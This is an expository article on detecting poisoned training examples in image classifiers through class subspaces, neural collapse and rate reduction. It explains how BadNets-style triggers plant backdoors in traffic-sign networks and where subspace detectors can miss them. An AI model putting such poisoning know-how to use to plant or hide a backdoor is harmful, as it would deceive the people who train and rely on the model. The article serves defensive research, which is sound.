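# Linear subspaces in deep network representations and the detection of poisoned training examples

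## What class subspaces and poisoned examples are

A deep neural network that classifies images passes each image through a series of layers to produce a score for every class. The intermediate layers produce long lists of numbers. Machine-learning security researchers study these numbers for signs of data poisoning, an attack in which someone slips altered examples into a network's training data.

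Suppose a network labels two images "speed limit". One shows a speed-limit sign. The other shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and the network has learned from poisoned data to label stop signs with that sticker as speed limits. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the network's internal activity to reflect the different reasons for the same label. They expected the ordinary sign to activate features of speed-limit signs, and the doctored sign to activate features of stop signs and the sticker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, expected authentic and poisoned images with the same label to lie in different linear subspaces, which are, roughly speaking, different flat regions of the space of activations.

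### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

The sticker example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, labelled as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To copies of stop-sign images they added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, changed the label to speed limit, and trained a network on the enlarged dataset. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a user who checked only the average would have noticed little. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs partly offset this in the average. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the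 photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, and speed limit is the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs. Stop is the source class. The backdoor is the rule the network has learned that links the trigger to the target class. The attack success rate, here 90.3%, is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker inserted or altered and that has the target label. An authentic example is an unaltered, correctly labelled training example of the target class, here a real speed-limit sign. A clean network is one trained without poisoned examples.

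The poisoning rate can mean a share of the target class or a share of the whole training set, and these can differ widely. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) randomly select images from the other classes, each with the same fixed probability, add a trigger and move them into the target class. (Neural collapse is the tendency of last-layer representations to shrink to symmetrically spread class means late in training.) With ten classes of 1,000 images and a probability of 10%, the target class gains about 900 poisoned images alongside its 1,000 authentic ones. The poisoned images then make up about 9% of the training set and 47% of the target class.

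Most work on detection assumes an attacker who can change some of the training data, including the labels, but does not control the training itself. Assumptions about the defender vary more. Chen and colleagues assume a defender who has the whole training set and the network, but no examples known to be clean. Wang and colleagues also assume access to the training set and the network, without knowledge of the trigger, but their method needs some clean test images to centre the data. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, assume a defender, such as the buyer of a trained network, who has the network and a few clean samples of each class but no training data. This defender can test whether the network contains a backdoor and which class it targets, but cannot search for poisoned training examples without the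 training set.

### Representations, subspaces and angles

Each layer of a deep network takes a vector and returns another. Layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. It multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by a table of weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$ called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$ to each entry. A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. With this $\phi$, a layer of two units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases turns the input (1, 2) into the weighted sums 3 and −1, then returns (3, 0). These outputs are called activations, and the vector (3, 0) is the input's representation at that layer. Real layers are much wider. In the handwritten-digit classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked, the last layer before the ten class scores has 512 units, so it represents each image as a point in a 512-dimensional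 space. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the labels in the training data, regardless of who supplied them.

Comparing the same images with and without a trigger shows how the trigger moves them in this space. If the sticker moves one image from (3, 0) to (3, 2) and another from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the shifts are (0, 2) and (1, 2). Their average, (0.5, 2), is the backdoor direction at that layer.

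A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet that passes through the origin. For example, all multiples of (1, 1) form a one-dimensional subspace of the plane. A class subspace is a low-dimensional subspace that lies close to the representations of one class. A flat sheet that misses the origin is called an affine subspace. Subtracting the mean of the data (centring) shifts it so that it passes through the origin.

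Centring can decide the result. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) gives the example of the two vertical lines x = −1 and x = +1. The smallest linear subspace that contains either line is the entire plane, so without centring the two are indistinguishable as subspaces. Centring each line on its own mean does not help, since both then become the line x = 0. The lines differ in position, which a comparison of orientations will miss.

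Any vector is the sum of its projection, which lies in a given subspace, and its residual, which is perpendicular to that subspace. For the vector (3, 1) and the line of multiples of (1, 1), the projection is (2, 2) and the residual is (1, −1). Their squared lengths, 8 and 2, add up to the vector's squared length, 10, so a fifth of the squared length lies outside the line. In general, if the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of $x$ is $QQ^\top x$ and the residual is $x - QQ^\top x$. A defender with ten clean samples can estimate a subspace of at most ten dimensions. If the class's subspace has thirty dimensions, authentic examples will have large residuals too.

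Researchers usually have to estimate a subspace from data, and the standard way is to use principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of vectors has the greatest variance, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a variance of 4.5 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical axis, so the first component is horizontal and accounts for 90% of the total. Whether these data count as "nearly one-dimensional" depends on the threshold, because one dimension is enough to capture 90% of the variance but capturing 95% takes two.

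Comparing two subspaces requires a list of angles, called the principal angles, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. Camille Jordan introduced them in 1875, and *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) defines them for the general case. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors, again one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to those already chosen. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share, and the subspaces are perpendicular if every angle is 90°.

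If the columns of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, the singular values of $Q_S^\top Q_T$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in three dimensions, with one plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, √3/2). The singular values are 1 and ½, so the angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share a line and are tilted 60° around it, but reporting only the smallest angle would make them look identical in orientation.

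The angles also set a lower bound on the residual. *Spectral Clustering Based on Local PCA* (2013) proves that a point in one subspace is at least *d* sin *θ* away from the other, where *d* is the point's distance from their intersection and *θ* is the smallest nonzero principal angle between the subspaces. In the tilted plane above, a point two units from the shared line has a residual of 2 sin 60°, or 1.73. If the planes met at 5°, the same point could have a residual of only 0.17, which ordinary noise in the representations could easily hide.

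### Means, hyperplanes and subspaces

Two groups of representations can have different means along an axis even when no cut-off on that axis separates them. For example, the groups {0, 10} and {4, 8} have means of 5 and 6, but 4 and 8 both lie between 0 and 10.

Separation by a hyperplane is a stronger condition than a difference in means. A hyperplane extends the idea of a cut-off to more dimensions. It is a line in the plane and a plane in ordinary space. If a hyperplane separates two groups, their means must differ, but the groups can still lie in the same subspace. For example, a cut-off at 3 separates {1, 2} from {5, 6}, and both groups lie on the same line.

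The groups can also lie in different subspaces while they agree in everything else. Return to the four points above and let the authentic examples be (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the poisoned ones (0, 1) and (0, −1). The groups sit on two perpendicular lines that cross at the origin. Both have their mean at the origin. No straight line separates them, because the segment between the authentic points crosses the segment between the poisoned points. Yet the residual from the horizontal line is 0 for each authentic example and 1 for each poisoned one, and a threshold of one half sorts them without error. The residual succeeds because it ignores sign: it treats points above and below the line alike, which no single hyperplane can do. (Where a layer replaces negative activations with zero, raw representations cannot fall on both sides of the origin, so the picture applies to centred data.)

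Methods that group points by nearness to a centre fail on such data. The most common, k-means, chooses two centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its own group's centre. The correct division of the four points gives a sum of 20, the same as with no division, because both groups are centred at the origin. The division with the smallest sum, 8, separates a single authentic point from the other three. Elhamifar and Vidal explain that points on a subspace can be spread along it in any way and need not gather around a centre. Park, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2014) make the same objection to distance-based methods in *Greedy Subspace Clustering*. If k-means fails to separate the two groups in a poisoned class, that is therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

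### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims. One is that, in a network trained on clean data, the representations of each class lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Researchers can test this by training a network on ordinary data and measuring the shape of each class's representations. These measurements don't show where a network would place poisoned examples, because the data contains none.

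Another claim is that poisoned examples of a class differ from authentic ones, which anyone who knows which examples are poisoned can check. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, for instance, had placed the triggers themselves, so they could average the activations of one of their traffic-sign networks separately over clean images and images with the trigger. They found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. This difference does not follow from the near-linearity of classes. Wang and colleagues assume that the features of different objects lie in different subspaces and conclude that "intuitively" the same holds for poisoned and authentic data. But training pushes the network to give both groups the same label, and it could do so by placing them in one subspace. The difference also does not require near-linearity, because two curved clouds of points can lie far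 apart.

A defender needs to be able to split an unlabelled mixture of poisoned and authentic examples. This relies on an assumption the literature calls latent separability, which is that poisoned and authentic examples with the same label can be told apart by their representations. The term doesn't specify what the defender must already know. In the example of the crossing lines, the residual test works for a defender who knows the authentic line. A defender who doesn't might substitute the first principal component of the mixture, which works for the four points as given. But if the poisoned points are moved out to (0, 4) and (0, −4), the first component becomes vertical and the same test flags the authentic examples instead.

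This is a general difficulty in subspace clustering, the problem of sorting points into unknown subspaces. *Subspace clustering of high-dimensional data* (2012) points out that one must know the groups to find the subspaces, and vice versa. *Robust subspace clustering* (2013) identifies small angles between subspaces and few points on a subspace as two factors that make the problem harder. Elhamifar and Vidal varied the smallest principal angle between subspaces from 6° to 60° in artificial data, and found that errors fell as either the angle or the number of points per subspace grew. An attacker has good reason to use few poisoned examples, which makes their subspace harder to find.

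Evidence for the defender's claim has to account for the detector's mistakes. A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of authentic examples that it flags. In a class with 1,000 authentic and 50 poisoned examples, a detector with rates of 90% and 5% flags 45 poisoned examples and 50 authentic ones, so more than half of the examples the defender discards are authentic. The evidence also has to cover unpoisoned classes. Chen and colleagues note that k-means, which their method uses, returns two clusters even when a class contains no poison, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether either cluster is suspect.

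## Measurements of class geometry in clean networks

A class of representations can be "nearly linear" in several senses. A hyperplane may separate it from the other classes, it may have shrunk to a tight cluster around its mean, or it may stretch along a subspace of several dimensions. Wang and colleagues need the last of these, since their detector identifies examples that fall outside the subspace of the authentic ones. They cite two papers in support. *Why Deep Learning Works* (Brahma, Wu and She, 2016) examines how flat data become in the higher layers of a network, and *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) examines how easily hyperplanes can separate the classes. Neither property is the same as lying near a low-dimensional subspace.

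### Flatness

As a photographed sign rotates, its pixel values trace a curved path through the space of all images. The images of a whole class form a many-dimensional version of such a curve, called a manifold. Brahma and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the higher layers of a network flatten these manifolds. They proposed several measures of how entangled the manifolds are, applied them to synthetic and real data, and reported that the results supported the hypothesis.

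Wang and colleagues adapted a flattening metric from this work. It compares two ways of measuring the distance between two representations of the same class: straight through the space, or along the data. On a curved arc, for example, the straight line takes a short cut. The two distances are almost equal for close neighbours and drift apart for distant points, as *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) shows for recordings of neurons. To estimate the distance along the data, one links each point to its nearest neighbours and adds up the links on the shortest path. With $N$ points there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If $\tilde r_G$ lists the normalised path distances for all pairs and $\tilde r_E$ the normalised straight-line distances, the metric is

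$$c = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\,\tilde r_G^\top \tilde r_E .$$

It is 0 when the two lists agree.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on German traffic signs, without poison. It classified 96.7% of clean test images correctly. For two of its classes they report these values:

| Layer | Stop sign | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2219 | 0.3278 |
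| Intermediate | 0.1551 | 0.2499 |
| Last | 0.0411 | 0.0831 |

The metric falls by a factor of about five for stop signs and four for speed limits. From this, the paper concludes that last-layer representations lie almost in a linear subspace. Two classes from one network are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the metric also has weaknesses.

One problem with the metric is that it can be low even when the points bend sharply. For example, suppose five points lie along a right-angled L, at (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), with links only between points one unit apart. The two ends are 4 units apart along the links but 2.83 in a straight line. The metric is 0.038 if "normalised" means subtracting the mean distance and dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.011 if it means only rescaling. Wang and colleagues do not specify the normalisation or how many neighbours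 they link. Either way, the L scores lower than the stop signs did in the last layer, so a value of 0.04 does not rule out a sharp bend.

More important for detection, a low value does not show that a class has few dimensions. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* distinguishes a manifold's intrinsic dimension from its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. The L has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of two, and the gap between the two is a rough sign of curvature. A round cloud that fills all 512 dimensions of a layer has no gap. The straight line between any two of its points stays inside the cloud, so with enough points the path along the data is close to that line and the metric is near 0. A subspace detector cannot find poisoned examples in such a class, because the class's subspace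 is the whole space and every poisoned example has a residual of zero.

The metric also depends on the number of points. When points are sparse, paths have to detour from one to the next, which can raise the metric even if the class isn't curved. A class with fewer dimensions needs fewer points to fill it, so the drop from input to last layer may reflect less curvature, fewer dimensions or both. The metric also can't distinguish a linear subspace from an affine one, since moving the whole class leaves every distance unchanged. Counting the principal components needed to capture, say, 95% of a class's variance would measure dimension more directly.

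### Linear probes and the problem of wide layers

Researchers often test linear separability with a linear probe. They freeze the trained network, take the representations at one layer and train a linear classifier to predict the class from them. If the probe is accurate, hyperplanes can separate the classes at that layer.

Every ordinary classifier ends in something like a probe, since it computes the class scores linearly from the last-layer representation. Once the network makes no errors on its training set, a hyperplane separates each pair of classes among the training representations at that layer. A probe there would only confirm what we already know from the training accuracy. Probes are more informative at earlier layers, and on images that neither the network nor the probe has trained on.

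Testing on new images matters because wide layers make separation easy. In a space of $N$ dimensions, with $N$ large, a hyperplane can almost always divide up to about $2N$ random points into two groups, however the points are assigned. A layer of 4,096 units could split about 8,000 random points even if its representations had no structure. A probe can therefore reach perfect accuracy on its training data just because the layer is wide.

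Nor does a successful probe reveal the shape of a class, since separable classes can each fill every dimension.

### Capacity, radius and dimension

Cohen and colleagues measured separability relative to the width of the layer. Their "object manifold" is the set of a layer's responses to images of one object, which in their main experiments means one class. They labeled each of $P$ classes plus or minus at random and asked whether a hyperplane in a layer of $N$ units can separate all the plus classes from all the minus classes. In their theory, when $P$ and $N$ are large, such a hyperplane almost always exists if $P$ is below $\alpha_c N$ and almost never exists if $P$ is above it. The manifold capacity $\alpha_c$ is in effect the largest number of classes per unit that can be separated in this way.

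The capacity is highest, at 2, when every class has shrunk to a single point. It is $2/M$ when each class consists of $M$ unrelated points, and $1/(D + \tfrac12)$ when each class fills an entire randomly oriented subspace of $D$ dimensions. A layer of 4,096 units could therefore separate about 200 such subspaces with 20 dimensions each, but only about 50 with 80 dimensions each.

Real classes are neither points nor endless planes, so the theory describes them by an effective radius and dimension. These come from the separating hyperplane. For any given labelling, each class contributes at most one anchor point to the hyperplane's position, a point that lies in the class or between its members. When the labels change or the other classes move, the anchor point changes as well. The radius $R_M$ and dimension $D_M$ summarise where it goes:

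$$R_M^2 = \langle \lVert \delta \tilde S \rVert^2 \rangle, \qquad D_M = \langle (\delta T \cdot \delta \hat S)^2 \rangle .$$

Here $\delta \tilde S$ is the displacement of the anchor point from the class centre, divided by the length of the centre vector, and $\delta \hat S$ is the unit vector in the same direction. The random vector $\delta T$ represents the influence of the other classes, and the angle brackets denote an average over $\delta T$. For a ball, $D_M$ is the ordinary dimension. For other shapes, it is the number of directions that matter for separation, which is not the same as the number of principal components.

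The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team drew five sets of 50 classes and sampled 4,096 units from each layer. For each class they used either all of its roughly 1,000 images or the 10% that AlexNet scored most confidently. With the 10% subset, AlexNet's mean dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity rose from the level of unrelated points to about ten times that level, with most of the gain in the last layers. The other two networks behaved similarly. Chung (2017) had earlier found in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* that capacity also rises in GoogLeNet, another image classifier.

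For $M$ random points, the theory predicts a dimension of about $0.73M$ and a radius of 1.46. The confident tenth of a class is about 100 images, so a class with no structure would have a dimension of about 73. The dimension of 80 measured at the input is therefore close to what the sample size alone would produce, and more images would probably have raised it. The final dimension of 20 is well below this baseline and is more informative about the network.

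Training causes the change. When Cohen and colleagues passed the same images through AlexNet with random weights, capacity and geometry hardly improved. When they used the trained network but shuffled the images among the classes, the values stayed constant across layers. The trained network therefore compresses real classes but not arbitrary sets of images.

They also tested whether radius and dimension account for the rise in capacity. When they replaced each class with a ball of the same radius and dimension, the capacities agreed closely with those of the original classes. When they let only the dimension change and kept the radius at its input value, the balls reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When only the radius changed, capacity barely improved. So most of the rise in capacity came from the drop in dimension. This favours the subspace picture,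 but only indirectly, because $D_M$ is defined by the hyperplanes and not by how closely the class fits a flat subspace.

In both AlexNet and VGG-16, the dimension of a class rises in the intermediate layers before it falls. This is partly because the network replaces negative activations with zero, which usually shrinks the radius of the class but adds dimensions. Pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, reduces both radius and dimension. A defender who works at a middle layer therefore cannot assume that a class has fewer dimensions there than in the input pixels.

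Cohen and colleagues also found that the directions in which different classes vary become less aligned in deeper layers, so the classes differ increasingly in orientation as well as position. This loss of alignment had little effect on capacity and matters little for separating classes with a hyperplane, but a detector that compares subspaces depends on it. However, they averaged alignment over classes of different objects, so their measurement does not show what would happen to two groups with the same label.

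A second set of experiments used single photographs that the researchers shifted or sheared by computer, with up to 16 pixels of displacement in images 64 pixels wide. Capacity rose almost 100-fold for the most strongly distorted images. For shifted images, much of the loss of dimensions came right after the input, as expected from convolutional layers, which apply the same filters everywhere in the image. These results are good evidence that networks learn to disregard position, but weaker evidence about classes, because versions of one photograph have far more in common than photographs of different pandas.

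Capacity alone does not determine the shape of a class. *Neural population geometry* (2021) points out that radius and dimension trade off, so small classes with many dimensions and large classes with few can have similar capacities. Cohen and colleagues also do not establish whether new images of a class would fall on the correct side of the hyperplanes. Most of the thousand images they used per class must have been training images, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

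### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, the last layer takes on a much simpler form. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how networks change when training continues to push the loss towards zero after they have stopped making errors on the training set. They named this simpler form neural collapse and defined it by four properties.

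First, variation within each class vanishes, so every training image's last-layer representation moves to its class mean. Second, the class means spread out symmetrically. Measured from the overall mean, they have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and the angle is 120°. With four, they form a regular tetrahedron, and with ten, the angle is 96.4°. Third, the classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. Fourth, the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

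Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models from three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, each with equal numbers of training images per class. They trained with 10 or 25 learning rates for each pairing of family and dataset, and kept the model with the lowest final test error. Training lasted 300 passes through the data for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets. They did not use altered copies of the images or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Leaving these out makes it easier to fit the training set exactly.

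They measured the symmetry by computing the variation in the lengths of the class means, the variation in the cosines between them, and the average distance of those cosines from $-1/(C-1)$. For the third property, they rescaled the weights and the means to a common size and took the squared difference. For the fourth, they counted the test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed. All these quantities fell during training and kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

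The measure of variation within classes deserves a closer look, because it is the one that bears on class subspaces. It is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their own class means and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for matrices like $\Sigma_B$ that have none. In one dimension, suppose two classes have means of −1 and 1 and every point lies 0.5 from its mean. Then $\Sigma_W$ is 0.25, $\Sigma_B$ is 1 and the measure is 0.125. If the points move to within 0.1 of their means, it falls to 0.005.

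In more dimensions, the pseudoinverse is zero in every direction in which the class means do not differ, so the measure ignores variation within classes in those directions. If two classes lie on Elhamifar and Vidal's vertical lines, x = −1 and x = +1, with the points of each class at heights of 5 and −5, the means differ only horizontally and all the variation within a class is vertical. The measure is exactly 0, although each class is 10 units long and the means are only 2 units apart. With ten classes in a layer of 512 units, the class means span at most nine dimensions, so the measure leaves out variation in at least 503.

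The nearest-mean test has the same limitation. Whether a point lies closer to one mean or another depends only on its position along the line that joins them, so moving it at right angles to all such lines doesn't change which mean is nearest. The other two properties concern only means and weights. The four tests would therefore give the same results whether each class had shrunk to a point or still stretched along a subspace perpendicular to the class means.

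The definition of collapse is stricter than this and requires all variation within a class to vanish. Later accounts often treat that as established. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review of simplified mathematical models of the effect, describes last-layer representations as occupying only as many dimensions as there are classes. That may well be true of many networks trained in this way, but showing it requires a measure of the total within-class variation, such as the trace of $\Sigma_W$ itself, relative to the squared distances between the class means.

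The gap matters for detecting poisoned examples because a backdoor might use those leftover directions. Two groups with the same label could differ along an axis that doesn't affect the class scores, and the collapse measures would not capture the difference.

### From training images to new ones

The tight clusters, where they exist, are made up of training images, and the test accuracies that Papyan and colleagues report show how far the compression carries over to new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their networks ended with test accuracies between 88.65% and 91.19%. On ImageNet, VGG ended with a test accuracy of 50.12%, although it had passed 99.6% on its training images. If its decisions approach the nearest-mean rule, about half of the new images lie closer to the mean of some other class than to the mean of their own.

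Between the point of zero training error and the last pass through the training data, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, and the median gain was 0.35 percentage points. It fell for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, and for DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

A defender who inspects the training set sees more compressed classes than one who estimates their shape from held-out images, because the network was trained on both the poisoned and the authentic examples. Wang and colleagues centre the data with clean test images and then search the training data. If the two sets have different means, this leaves an offset in every training example, poisoned or not.

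### Which version holds best

Linear separability is the best-supported sense of "nearly linear". It must hold for the last-layer training representations of any network that fits its training set, and Cohen and colleagues show that it improves with depth in several networks and depends on training. It is also the sense that helps a defender least, because the hyperplanes separate classes with different labels. Training does not require a hyperplane between authentic and poisoned examples that share a label.

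Evidence that classes collapse to their means comes from 21 pairings of network and dataset, but it covers only the last layer, balanced classes, training well past zero error, and the directions in which the class means differ. Cohen and colleagues' AlexNet fits this description less well. Once the components that all the class centres share are removed, its final radius of 0.8 means that a class's anchor points are, on average, almost as far from their centre as the centre is from the origin. The classes are smaller than they were at the input, but still far from being single points. This may be partly because AlexNet's standard training uses dropout and altered copies of the images.

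Where collapse is complete, all of a class's representations sit at the same point. If that point is nonzero, they span a one-dimensional subspace, the line through the origin and that point. With ten classes and the overall mean as the origin, any two of these lines meet at 83.6°, so they are almost perpendicular. Subtracting the class's own mean instead removes the line and leaves only the variation around that mean. A detector that uses data centred this way therefore searches for structure in the variation that collapse is supposed to remove.

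Subspace detectors rely on each class lying near a linear subspace of several dimensions, and this version of the claim has the least direct evidence. Wang and colleagues' flattening values are low, but a curved class, a round cloud or a tight cluster can score just as low. The effective dimension of about 20 in AlexNet is more persuasive, since it is far below both the 4,096 sampled units and the baseline for random points. Even so, a defender with ten clean images of a class could recover at most half of a subspace that size.

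AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2017. Transformers, which now dominate large models, build their representations differently, so a figure such as 20 dimensions may not apply to them. Defenders can check their own network by estimating a subspace from some clean images of a class and testing whether other clean images of that class have small residuals.

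## What theories of class collapse predict for poisoned examples

A classifier's training loss depends on the labels, and poisoned examples have the same label as the authentic examples of the target class. If training moves the last-layer representations of each class to their mean, as in neural collapse, poisoned and authentic examples should end up at the same point. A defender who looks only at the last layer could not tell them apart. How much to trust this prediction depends on why classes collapse.

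### The unconstrained features model

Most theoretical work on neural collapse relies on a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It leaves out every layer before the last representation and treats each training example's representation as a free variable. The justification is that a network with enough weights can map its training images to almost any representations.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analyse a version that is close to ordinary training. With $C$ classes of $n$ examples each, they minimise

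$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{k,i}+b,\,k)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the representation of example $i$ in class $k$, $H$ contains all the representations, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The remaining terms penalise large values, much as weight decay does in ordinary training.

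Collapse within a class follows from the shape of this function. Each representation appears only in its own loss term and penalty, so when $W$ and $b$ are fixed, its best value does not depend on the other representations. Cross-entropy is convex in $h$ and the squared length is strictly convex, so their sum has a single minimum. This sum is the same function for every example with label $k$, so all of them have the same best representation.

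The length penalty also removes variation that has no effect on the class scores. If a representation has a component perpendicular to every row of $W$, deleting it leaves the scores unchanged and lowers the penalty. In the model, classes therefore shrink even in directions that the usual measure of collapse does not cover. Real training penalises the weights, not the representations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this indirectly limits the length of the representations, provided the inputs are bounded. But a limit on overall length is weaker than a separate penalty on every example, so the model is least reliable about the directions in which a backdoor could go undetected.

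The symmetry between classes follows from a limit on their average cosine and the convexity of the loss. For $C$ vectors of length one, the squared length of their sum is $C$ plus the cosines of all $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The class means reach this limit when they sum to zero. Because the loss is convex, an uneven arrangement raises the loss on crowded pairs of classes more than it lowers the loss on the others, so the best arrangement gives every pair the same angle. Zhu and colleagues prove this by bounding the whole function from below and finding when it reaches the bound. The proof assumes classes of equal size and at least as many dimensions as classes. It also shows that each representation equals its class's weight vector times $\sqrt{\lambda_W/(\lambda_H n)}$.

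Zhu and colleagues show that when there are more dimensions than classes, every stationary point of the function is either a global optimum or a saddle with a downward direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids getting stuck at a saddle. They trained a ResNet18 on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, and the network collapsed each time. It also collapsed when they trained on random labels.

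Collapse within a class can also occur without room for a symmetric arrangement. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes gradient descent on a similar function when there may be more classes than dimensions. Under their conditions, each class still shrinks to a point, and the points spread out as far as the space allows. Four classes in a plane, for example, end up at the corners of a square.

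### The merging prediction

The function above does not depend on where an example came from. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" contributes the same terms as a real speed-limit sign, so the same representation is best for both. This argument does not depend on class sizes, so it holds even when poisoning makes the target class much larger than the rest. The random-label experiment also supports this conclusion, since it shows that a network can collapse groups of images that have nothing in common.

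At the predicted optimum, the last-layer representation of every example in the target class equals the class mean. A detector that uses only this representation would have to flag all of the examples or none, so its true and false positive rates would be equal.

To be tractable, the model assumes that representations can be chosen freely. Kothapalli (2022) notes in the review *Neural Collapse* that this disconnects them from all earlier layers, including the input. The model therefore cannot show whether a network would have difficulty giving two kinds of image similar representations. Kothapalli also describes a more general argument that does not need this assumption. Replacing every output for a class with the class average never raises the expected cross-entropy. For example, if two images in a two-class problem have scores of 1 and 3 in favour of the correct class, their average loss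 is 0.18. If both scored 2, it would be 0.13. But this argument applies only to class scores, and different representations can produce the same scores.

### Rate reduction and classes with several dimensions

A different training objective gives a different geometry. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, designed one to produce class subspaces directly. It rests on the coding rate, roughly the number of bits per example needed to store a set of representations with error $\epsilon$. For $m$ representations in $d$ dimensions, the columns of $Z$, the rate is

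$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big).$$

The rate grows as the representations fill more directions. Training maximises $\Delta R = R - R^c$, where $R$ is the rate of the whole dataset and $R^c$ is the average rate of the individual classes, weighted by class size. The whole dataset should therefore fill as much space as possible, and each class as little as possible. Longer vectors also raise the rate, so Yu and colleagues fix the vectors' lengths.

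Consider two equally large classes of unit vectors in four dimensions, with $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$:

| Arrangement | $R$ | $R^c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite points on one line | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Single points on perpendicular axes | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| Perpendicular planes, each filled evenly | 3.17 | 2.32 | 0.85 |

For two classes, neural collapse predicts the opposite points, which score zero because the coding rate ignores sign and both classes lie on one line. The two planes score highest. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if the space is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, the optimal class subspaces are perpendicular and each has the highest dimension allowed. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the same principle in textbook form.

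Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a 128-dimensional output on CIFAR-10 for rate reduction, and the representations of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. When they trained the same network with cross-entropy, its representations varied much less. Subspace detectors would therefore suit networks trained for rate reduction, but almost all the networks in poisoning experiments are trained with cross-entropy.

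Rate reduction was also more robust than cross-entropy to wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues randomly corrupted 10% of the training labels, accuracy was 91.16% with rate reduction and 90.91% with cross-entropy. At 50% corruption, it was 84.30% and 60.37%. Based on the coding rates during training, they suggest that the method compresses only the correctly labelled examples, but they leave open why it is so robust. Random errors are easier to resist than a backdoor, because the mislabelled images share no trigger that the network could learn to associate with the wrong label.

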